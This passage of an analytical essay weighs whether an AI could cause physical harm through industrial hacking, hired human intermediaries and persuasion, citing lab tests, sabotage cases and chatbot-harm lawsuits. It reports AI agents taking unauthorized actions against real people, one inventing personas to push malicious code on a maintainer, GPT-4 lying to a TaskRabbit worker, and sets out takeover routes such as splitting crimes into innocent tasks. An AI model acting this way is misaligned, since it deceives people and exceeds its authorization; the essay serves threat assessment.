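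Zero Energy contains no industrial controllers, so it cannot show whether the Astra models could sabotage a plant. It is still relevant because attackers usually reach industrial machinery through the office network, and Mythos Preview got stuck on the office computers in Cooling Tower in April. Researchers chose the targets in all these tests, but in several other 2026 evaluations, including one described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AI agents acted on outside systems without authorization.

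### Tests on industrial systems

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, had already used Claude against a model water-treatment plant in the summer of 2025. They wanted to help defenders, who like to re-create a known attack on their own systems, fix whatever it exploited, and run it again to test the fix. This can take a team of experts weeks. PNNL built a system called ALOHA, in which Claude turns a person's written description of an attack into commands.

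Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says ALOHA re-created an attack on the model plant in three hours, a task PNNL would have expected to take several weeks. The attack had more than 100 steps, according to SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. During one run, a tool the researchers had supplied to bypass a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known method without being told to.

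People described the attack to Claude, so the experiment shows little about whether Claude could have worked out how to damage a water plant. But it suggests that someone with a good plan may no longer need a team to carry it out. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced with much stronger models.

The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to plan an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models produced a successful plan in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32 per cent. The best American model that anyone can download and run succeeded in 5 per cent, and the best foreign one in 36 per cent. Frenos did not name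 the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker ones lacked the skill or refused to help. The models never carried out the plans, so nobody knows how many would have worked on a real plant.

The consulting firm Booz Allen let AI models act on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models achieved every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. They had not seen the systems before, and they found other ways forward when blocked.

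Of these results, Booz Allen's is the most direct evidence that AI can make up for an attacker's ignorance of industrial systems. It is weaker evidence that AI can wreck those systems, because making a machine move is much easier than making it destroy itself. Booz Allen and Frenos both sell cybersecurity services, so alarming results help their business.

### How much of the missing knowledge can AI supply?

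Much of what a saboteur needs to know has been published, and language models learn from enormous amounts of technical writing. A model can pass on the contents of an engineering manual to any user it doesn't refuse. Help Net Security reports that, according to researchers at the security company Kaspersky, industrial firms are also asking public AI models about their own engineering problems. The researchers expect the knowledge that accumulates there to be used against industry eventually.

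The details of a particular plant are harder to get. Manuals don't cover how much pressure an old pipeline can still take, or which of two identical valves a technician rewired ten years ago. An attacker has to find these details in the plant's own files or learn them by watching its controllers. AI is suited to this work, which is mostly patient reading. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that AI "doesn't have the problem with patience". But some facts about a plant are known only to the people who work there.

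If AI can learn the layout of one plant cheaply, it can do the same for many, and hackers might no longer have to choose between crude attacks on many sites and ruinous damage at one. A hundred GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy would cost about $17,000 at the typical cost per run. Nobody has shown that studying a hundred industrial plants would cost as little, let alone wrecking them. If it did, the variety of equipment would protect industry much less than it has until now.

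### From a range to a real plant

In a simulated plant, software calculates how the equipment would respond to each command. The simulation can only go wrong in ways its designers thought to include, and an attack counts as a success when the AI model reaches a goal they set. Real equipment has worn parts and undocumented repairs, so a command that would burst a simulated pipe might do nothing to the real one, or might trip a shutdown, as the Triton hackers' mistake did in Saudi Arabia.

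A range like Cooling Tower also has no operators, who in a real plant might hear a pump straining or see that a tank is too full, and switch to manual control. Attackers can delay that response. Help Net Security reports that a group, which American agencies believe has links to Iran, has been connecting to industrial controllers in US water and energy systems since at least March 2026. The group needs no special hacking technique, because the controllers are open to the internet and accept commands from the manufacturer's own software. It has replaced the figures on operators' screens with numbers it chose.

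Organizations may also be unable to sustain manual control for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

The biggest difference between a simulated plant and a real one may be that the simulation generally lacks independent safety systems. No model can send a command to a relief valve, but such devices protect only against the dangers that engineers foresaw.

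Sabin points out that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected network traffic, so even a failed attack might disrupt a real plant. Frenos and AISI both think better supporting software would have improved their models' results, and AISI says larger budgets and human guidance would have too.

More realistic tests are possible. Computer Weekly reports that the SANS Institute was to provide a working power generation system with real industrial controllers for NATO's 2026 Locked Shields exercise in Estonia, and that 16 teams would have to defend it against live attacks. Testing an AI attacker against those teams would give much better evidence about real power plants than Cooling Tower can.

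### What defenders gain

An AI model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner, who may be able to fix it first. In November OpenAI introduced a model for this purpose. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes, while staying within the limits that users set. PNNL's researchers want to use ALOHA to check whether a software patch fixes the flaw it is meant to fix. The security experts interviewed in Alspach's *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026) expect AI to make specialized industrial systems easier to attack, but also to give their defenders new tools.

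Defenders of industrial equipment will probably benefit from AI more slowly than attackers, because they have to fix flaws as well as find them. Sabin notes that many operators are short of staff and money, and testing or upgrading a system can interrupt an essential service. Some old controllers cannot be patched. An AI model can write a fix overnight, but the plant may have to wait months for a shutdown to install it.

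In the meantime, owners can better protect their plants without AI by taking controllers off the open internet and replacing factory passwords. At Monterrey, a good password was enough. Dragos doubts that such measures will be enough on their own as models improve, and also advises plants to monitor their control networks to catch intruders who have already got in.

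## Can someone who is only online get strangers to do physical work?

An AI that could not break into a factory's computers might instead pay somebody to set fire to the factory. Spies, terrorist planners and jailed gang leaders have long used hired, deceived or frightened people to do physical work in places they cannot go themselves. Their results are probably the best guide to how well this would work for an AI.

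### A warehouse fire in London

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports, using figures from the intelligence firm Dragonfly, that Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of the recorded sabotage and other hostile acts in Europe before 2022, but fewer than one in ten since 2024. People recruited through messaging apps now do much of this work instead.

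One of the jobs arranged by online recruiters was a fire on the night of 20 March 2024 at a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The judge's sentencing remarks in the Central Criminal Court case *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) trace how the order reached the man who lit the petrol from the Wagner Group, a Russian private army that Britain has banned as a terrorist organization. In 2023 and 2024, a Wagner-linked channel on the messaging app Telegram, with more than 500,000 subscribers, carried at least eight advertisements asking people in Europe to contact an account named "Privet Bot". The recruiters needed very few replies, so the advertisements could work even if almost all of the channel's readers ignored them.

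Dylan Earl, a drug dealer in Leicester, got to know Privet Bot after joining a similar channel in June 2023. He passed the job on without going near the warehouse.

| Who | Part in the fire | Who brought them in | Knew it was for Russia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earl, 20 | Arranged it remotely | Wagner accounts on Telegram | Yes |
| Reeves, 22 | Found someone to do it | Earl | Only afterwards |
| Mensah, 21 | Planned and filmed it | Reeves, a friend from college | Only afterwards |
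| Rose, 21 | Lit the petrol | Mensah, who lived nearby | Only afterwards |
| Asmena, 19 | Found a driver and waited in the car | Mensah | Only afterwards |
| The driver | Drove them there and back | Asmena, through his mother | Acquitted of knowing involvement |

Mensah streamed the fire live to Earl's phone. A lorry driver who had been in his cab tried to put it out. Flats stood five metres from the warehouse wall. Sixty firefighters attended, and nobody was hurt. The judge put the overall cost at about £1.3 million and pointed out that no Russian had crossed a border or risked capture.

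The paymasters thought the work clumsy, apparently refused to pay the full fee, and told Earl to get approval for the time and place of the next fire. Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, but there is no evidence that he received it. Earl went on to plan the kidnapping of a Russian dissident and attacks on his restaurant and wine shop in Mayfair. Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire and had caught the other four by August. Their total sentences ranged from eight years for Asmena to 23 for Earl, whose crimes also included drug dealing.

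### How common this is, and what holds it back

*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research foundation, counts 151 Russian-backed incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026 and identifies 172 people who took part. About 95 per cent had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and nearly all of them did it for the money. Recruiters often began with a simple task for a very small fee, then offered more money for more serious tasks.

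*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the system to the gig economy. Researchers who posed as recruits on Telegram only had to send a copy of a passport or a few personal details, which nobody checked, and the recruiter then showed them a list of tasks to choose from. Graffiti might earn a few dollars and putting up a camera $400, while offers for the most serious crimes, such as murder, have reached $10,000.

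The method is still spreading. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) for the year to September 2026. Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14, and incidents with explosive devices from 4 to 11.

Nobody knows what share of these saboteurs get caught. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's criminal army strikes Europe from within in a wave of attacks* summarizes an earlier edition of the ICCT count, in which attackers carried out 89 of 110 incidents and the authorities foiled 21. The true number of foiled plots is probably higher, because security services keep some of them secret. But Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, and ICCT says investigators rarely identify the culprits. Ukraine has made far more arrests. The New Times' *FT* (2025), relaying the Financial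 Times, reports that Ukraine's security service arrested more than 700 people for spying, arson or planned bombings in a little over a year, a quarter of them under 18.

Hired strangers are unreliable. Newkey-Burden's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs* mentions a recruit named Serhi who did not go through with an arson and still got an eight-year sentence. Their employers are unreliable too. An 18-year-old who attacked an IKEA store in Vilnius received a used car instead of the €10,000 he had been promised. Recruits who are cheated have little reason to work for the same people again.

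Most of the tasks are also simple. The IISS says unskilled recruits are by far the largest group, and that Russia still sends its own officers on highly skilled operations against the most important targets. A growing number of semi-skilled recruits can use home-made bombs, so the gap in skill between recruits and officers may be narrowing. But the campaign has not significantly reduced European military aid to Ukraine, which was its main purpose. Even with money and experienced spies, Russia has caused only local and mostly repairable physical damage in four years of hiring strangers online.

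That fits the moderate version of the objection, but it is not conclusive, because Russia may have been holding back. A mass killing in a NATO country could start a war that Russia does not want, and that risk might not deter an AI.

### Terrorists and prisoners

Islamic State used the same method to kill people. Its planners guided attackers in other countries by encrypted message, a practice Lawfare calls virtual planning. HSToday explains that the term excludes attackers who had trained or fought with the group, so the planners had generally never met the people they were instructing.

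The results were mostly poor. *The Cybercoaching of Terrorists* (Mueller, 2017) describes one recruit who accidentally shot himself in the leg and another who was supposed to run people over but used an axe because he had no driving permit. A third blew up only himself, and a fourth wore a suicide vest too weak to break a nearby flowerpot. Mueller thought the planners' only real "success" up to then was the murder of an 85-year-old priest in France by two teenagers.

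At least eight American plots since 2014 had involved this kind of remote contact, according to Rappler's *Study*, a news report on research by Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens. Their paper, *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (2017), reports that targeted strikes killed three members of one group of online recruiters in 2015 and 2016. An air strike could not kill an AI in the same way, although people could close its accounts or shut down its servers.

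Some deadlier attacks may belong on the list. According to Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, the man who killed 12 people at a Berlin Christmas market in 2016 had been in touch with Islamic State over Telegram at least once, but one contact does not show that anyone directed him. The stronger case is the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, which killed more than 140 people. Lawfare reports that one of the gunmen said in an interrogation video that an online preacher had approached him on Telegram and offered him money. A confession to Russian interrogators is poor evidence, but if it is true, a stranger on a messaging app helped bring about a massacre far worse than any recorded sabotage by hired recruits.

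Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the comparison with crime bosses in prison. For example, in May 2006 the jailed leaders of the First Capital Command, a Brazilian prison gang, used mobile phones to coordinate prison riots and attacks on the police across the state of São Paulo. The attackers killed dozens of officers and guards. The harm was serious and affected a whole region, though it lasted only days.

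The comparison makes an AI's position look stronger than it would be. The gang's leaders had spent more than ten years building their organization face to face inside the prisons. Members outside knew that if they disobeyed, they might one day share a prison with the people they had crossed. An AI would start without a reputation or an enforcer, so few people would believe its threats to have them beaten. It could more credibly threaten to publish their secrets, which it could do by itself.

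### AI systems that give people work

An early test with an AI involved a much smaller job. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, outside researchers had it try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its actions, but today's agents can use one themselves.

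They can also hire people more openly. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets people hire themselves out to AI agents by the hour, and early jobs included delivering flowers and holding up a sign. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and asked Andon's staff to fill the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. Andon later gave an AI agent its own shop in the city, and the agent hired people to work there. A company run by humans backed both shops, which made it much easier to rent premises and pay staff.

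If Anyone Builds It gives two more examples of AI bringing people together physically. In June 2025, about two dozen people came to a San Francisco park for a storytelling event that a group of AI agents had planned and invited the public to. In Dublin in 2024, hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, after a website that used AI to help write its listings advertised it. People ran the site and published the listing, so it is a stretch to say that an AI caused the crowd, and the episode is better evidence that people do little checking before they travel across a city.

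All of this work was harmless, and people enjoyed much of it as a novelty. It shows that AI can find people, instruct them and get them paid, but not that they would commit a crime for an AI. The Leyton fire is better evidence on that point, even though no AI was involved. Reeves agreed to arrange an arson for an unknown client after someone online told him the target was a "bad person". He did not ask what was in the warehouse. He would probably have agreed even if the client had been a program, and he had no obvious way to find out.

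### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI model tried to deceive a stranger into helping it, though no one had told it to. AISI was running seven models through a hacking challenge on a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

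In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent files to other people, and one member of the public who suspected a trick opened the code in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

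AISI had made such behaviour easier than normal by giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, mistaken instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was not surprised, saying in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." AISI also cannot tell how far the agent believed it was writing to real people. This uncertainty matters a great deal for judging the agent's motives but much less for judging its abilities, because a real person received the messages either way.

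The agent was trying to get an approval on a website, which is very different from getting someone to do physical work. It failed, but the person whose approval it needed had good reason to inspect the code first, whereas a courier has no similar reason to open a parcel. AISI itself says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert. Its security staff stopped the tests within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but by then the unauthorized activity had been going on for about three days. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that several recent incidents of this kind shared the same failing, which was that nobody was watching the agents as they worked.

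### Splitting a harmful job into innocent tasks

The maintainer could see the malicious code and reject it. Someone planning harm can try to prevent this by dividing the job so that most of the workers never see the harmful part. Honest customers pay people every day to photograph a building, rent a van or deliver a sealed box. A worker who does one of these tasks has little reason for suspicion, and may never learn what the other workers did.

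Russian recruiters already do some of this. The Record describes recruiters disguising tasks for minors as a game, and the IISS says some of the Russian recruiters' recruits may not know what is in the packages they carry. In the summer of 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania caught fire or exploded at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham. DHL staff had moved them across Europe as part of their normal work, so they too were human intermediaries.

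Recruiters can also tell people most of the truth about a job but hide the danger to them. The Irish Times' *Russia grooms Ukrainian teens as spies, saboteurs and unwitting suicide bombers* (2025) reports that two boys aged 15 and 17 agreed to bomb a Ukrainian railway station. Their handlers allegedly detonated the bomb remotely while one of the boys was still carrying it.

Splitting a job among several people reduces the number who must knowingly do wrong, but usually not to zero. Somebody had to build the devices inside the DHL parcels, and nobody could have poured petrol around the Leyton warehouse without knowing why. Most of the people arrested in Ukraine knew what they were doing.

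Relying on several people also gives a plan more ways to fail. Suppose a job needs ten people, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing their part properly. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. Hiring two people for every part would raise this to about 90 per cent, because a part would fail only if both of them did. But if each of the 20 people had a 2 per cent chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one did so would be about 33 per cent.

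These invented numbers illustrate a real trade-off. An AI could manage thousands of hires at once, so it could assign the same task to far more people than a human recruiter could, but every extra hire would add to the risk of exposure. The importance of a single report would depend on the task. A worker who tells the police about an odd delivery may give them almost no useful information.

### Checks on identity and money

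Paying people leaves traces. Banks and regulated exchanges have to verify their customers' identities, so an AI, which has no identity documents, would need a stolen identity, a person to open the account, or a service that doesn't verify identity. RUSI found that such services are common. Russia pays many of its recruits in cryptocurrency, which they exchange for cash at small, lightly regulated desks. One expert counted 15 such operators on a single street in Toronto.

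Payment is still a weak point. A Canadian teenager who received about $600 in Bitcoin for scouting in Poland had to travel there from Denmark to turn it into cash. In another case, investigators traced payments of about $1,000 each to three saboteurs to a single broker's digital wallet. If the police had known about the wallet early enough, they might have identified each new saboteur as the money arrived, but they usually identify such wallets only after making arrests.

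Stricter checks would do most to stop payments for openly criminal work. They would do less to stop an apparently ordinary company from paying a courier by bank transfer, because nothing about the payment looks wrong. In that case, the main protection is a worker who notices something odd and reports it. RUSI recommends explaining the schemes to the groups that recruiters target, and rewarding people who report suspicious offers.

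### Does an AI need loyal co-conspirators?

In Understanding AI, Lee argues that an AI would need co-conspirators who kept quiet for months or years. He grants that it might trick a few gullible people but doubts that it could inspire lasting loyalty in a significant number.

The Leyton arsonists were not loyal to anyone. Earl offered Reeves the job on 20 March, and the warehouse was on fire that night. Mensah began asking for his money almost at once. Earl worked with the Wagner accounts for much longer but never met the people behind them. ICCT classes him as a believer in the Russian cause, but the judge, who had read his messages, concluded that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed". People who have their own reasons to help do not need to be devoted to whoever is asking, as the local allies of the Spanish conquerors in Mexico also showed.

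Lee is right that people trust their friends more than strangers, and this helped the Leyton recruiters. They had to persuade only one stranger, Earl. Reeves then brought in a friend, who brought in a neighbour, and so on down to a driver whom Asmena knew through his mother. ICCT found that friends were often crucial in recruiting young people, and that about 90 per cent of the perpetrators it identified had worked with at least one other person.

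Lee's doubts about secrecy are better founded. Reeves boasted to a close friend about his new contacts. Earl told Ashton Evans, a drug dealer in Wales, about the fire in advance and later tried to recruit him for the Mayfair attack. Evans did not go to the police, and even offered to help. The police made arrests after the warehouse fire but in time to prevent the attack on the restaurant. A short job can succeed despite careless accomplices, but a plan that depends on such people keeping quiet for years is unlikely to survive, because the police have time to find them.

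A long project does not have to depend on loyalty either. Lee's example of a vast undertaking is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Most of its tens of thousands of workers did not know they were helping to make a bomb. They worked for wages and other usual reasons, and their employer told them as little as possible. An AI behind a respectable-looking company might keep people working in the same way, and copies of it could do much of the planning that the project's leaders did.

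But the United States government could guard its sites, punish people who talked, and confide in the scientists who had to understand the weapon. An AI that hid behind a company could not guard sites or punish people who talked, and it would take a great risk every time it confided in someone. The specialists it needed most would be the hardest to deceive, because they would be likely to recognize what they were being asked to make. Lee's objection is still strong for a project that takes years and needs many such specialists.

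## Can conversation with an AI lead people to harm themselves or others?

The men who burned the warehouse in Leyton did it for money. Other people do harm because of their beliefs or their devotion to someone, and an AI that could create beliefs and devotion by talking would not have to pay anyone. Lee doubts that an AI could do this well, arguing in Understanding AI that friendship and meeting in person make people easier to persuade.

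Researchers have tested part of this claim in experiments where paid participants discuss politics with a chatbot for about ten minutes. The evidence about harm comes mostly from court cases about people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months before a death or an attack.

### Ten minutes with a persuasive chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to the model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. In an average set-up, people moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group who had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to one of the models, GPT-4o, people still showed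 about 40 per cent of the original effect.

In these experiments, telling the models to use plenty of facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving them personal information, such as a person's reasons for their opinion, added only 0.43 points, although a common fear is that an AI will study a person and find exactly the right words for them. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 per cent of the models' checkable claims were inaccurate.

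A smaller study seemed to show that GPT-4 is much more persuasive when it has personal information about the other person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, put 900 people into short online debates against either GPT-4 or another person. Some of the opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when the opponent was a person without them. Without the details, GPT-4 was not detectably more persuasive than a human.

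The article originally reported that personal details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error behind that finding. The corrected result is compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one, so the much bigger British experiments are the better guide. But the models in both studies had only people's survey answers to work with. A chatbot that had read someone's private messages for two years would have far more information, and neither study shows how much more persuasive that would make it.

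*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. None of the 275 people whose persuasiveness the researchers estimated individually did reliably better than the AI.

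The models seem to have been more persuasive mostly because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

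These effects had mostly worn off when the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

### From an opinion to an act

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everybody moved 10 points, or that one person in ten moved 100 points and the rest did not move. The difference matters a lot for whether somebody will do something drastic. In the contest with the debaters and other human persuaders, 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. So some people did change sides, which could matter in a close election, but changing a survey answer takes no effort and carries no risk.

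Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also measured behaviour. They had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, which required entering a name and email address on another website. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

The correlation between how much a chatbot set-up changed opinions and how many extra petition signatures it produced was close to zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing minds but the worst for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. This suggests that a chatbot gets people to act mostly by prompting those who are already inclined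 to, although this might not be true of violence.

The same caution applies to money. Hackenburg's team also had an AI model compete with professional fundraisers for donations to Save the Children. People could keep or donate a £1 bonus, and the AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for the fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes other experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave.

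Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors gave up at most £1. No ethics committee would let researchers test whether a chatbot can talk people into hurting someone.

### Deaths and attacks after conversations with chatbots

Most of the known cases are American lawsuits by bereaved families. A complaint gives one side's account. When the company asks a judge to dismiss it, the judge generally assumes the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. A family can therefore get past this stage without having proved anything about the chatbot.

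Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a service for talking to invented characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including the wrongful death claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

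Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, also died by suicide. His parents' complaint against OpenAI alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it became his "closest confidant" over thousands of exchanges (Fortune, 2025). The family also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

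In Connecticut in 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT strengthened his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit brought on behalf of Soelberg's estate. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the dispute was about whether the suit overlapped too much with a state court case. The ruling did not address ChatGPT's effect on Soelberg.

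The suit against Google over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, comes closest to the fears about AI catastrophe. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) summarizes the allegations made by Gavalas's father. Gavalas talked to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which answered in a synthetic voice, and came to believe that it was his conscious wife and was trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. In September 2025 he allegedly went there armed to intercept a truck and stage a "catastrophic accident", but no truck came. He killed himself a few days later. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

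If the father's account is right, a chatbot sent a man who was prepared for violence to a real place, without paying him. Nobody else was hurt, partly because the truck never appeared, but a program that was actually planning an attack would presumably have chosen a real one.

The number of such lawsuits is growing. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, December 2026) counted 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general had also sued the company on a single day that October. The number of suits is a poor measure of the evidence because lawyers coordinate them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the states' complaints.

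On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, where he said he had come to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences and received a nine-year sentence. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the Replika app.

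### Did the conversations cause the harm?

The Chail case has a detailed public record because the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) records that Chail bought his weapon on 9 November 2021 and joined Replika on 2 December. He told a psychiatrist that he had formed his plan early that year. If that is right, his Replika chatbot, Sarai, cannot have given him the idea.

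Talking to Sarai may still have made Chail more likely to go through with the plan. When he called himself an assassin and asked whether he was mad, the chatbot said it did not think so. Three days before the break-in, he asked whether he could act sooner than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. One of the psychiatrists thought he would have been particularly vulnerable to this encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. But Sarai had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this inside the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it.

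Chail's conversations with Sarai may have encouraged the attack, helped to stop it, or both. Even with the messages, his journal and evidence from three psychiatrists, it is hard to say what he would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case raises the same difficulty. But a long history of suicidal thoughts does not rule out ChatGPT as a contributing cause, because somebody who has been at risk for years might have gone on living without the conversations.

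Individual cases are even harder to interpret because so many people use chatbots. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If 500 million people use chatbots regularly and their suicide rate is typical, about 45,000 of them will die by suicide each year even if chatbots have no effect. Many will have talked to a chatbot shortly before they died, so a few dozen lawsuits cannot show that chatbots raise the risk.

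They cannot show that the effect is small, either. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among their users by 1 per cent, that would be 450 extra deaths a year, far too few to stand out in national statistics. A 1 per cent reduction would save as many people and be just as hard to detect, and prevented deaths do not lead to lawsuits.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show how talking to ChatGPT affects these people, because they may seek out a chatbot when they are already in distress.

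AI companies are in the best position to find out whether conversation with an AI leads people to harm themselves or others. They often test two versions of a model on randomly assigned groups of users before deciding which to release. If one version flattered people more, the company could compare how often users in each group later showed signs of delusion or suicidal intent. Deaths would be too rare and too hard to trace for most such tests, but warning signs are much more common.

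A single death would count against the strong version of the objection. It would be surprising if hundreds of millions of people had confided in chatbots and none had come to serious harm as a result. But no ruling in these cases so far has found that a chatbot caused a death.

### Friends without bodies

Lee wrote in 2023 that an AI would have no friends. In 2025, many users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. *If Anyone Builds It* stresses that GPT-4o was not trying to build a following, and asks what a smart AI could do if it tried.

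The protests show that people can become attached to a program without its makers intending it, and that this attachment can make the program harder to switch off. But complaining online took little effort. The users were asking for the return of a product they liked, and few would have broken the law to get it back.

Gavalas may have been willing to go much further. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* reports that, according to the complaint, he believed he had been chosen to lead a war to free Gemini from captivity. The idea that an AI might talk somebody into releasing it is much older. Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky tested it in a few role-plays over text chat, playing the AI and sometimes persuading the other player to let him out. These role-plays are weak evidence because he kept the conversations secret, the players were volunteers,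 and everyone knew that no real AI would escape.

The experiments count against part of Lee's argument about trust. The AI models were strangers to the people they talked to and communicated only by text, yet they were more persuasive than professional canvassers. But the canvassers worked under the same limits, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust, and that humans may be more or less persuasive face to face than in text. So Lee could still be right that a friend in the room is more persuasive than any chatbot.

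A chatbot can also become something like a friend, given enough time. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except the chatbot Sarai. He hid his plan from his family but told Sarai, which is close to the secrecy that Lee thought an AI could not inspire. The secrecy is incomplete because the company may be able to read the messages. O'Brien reports that in 2025 OpenAI detected and banned the account of a Canadian who was using ChatGPT in connection with violence, and considered calling the police. She opened a second account, and months later killed eight people.

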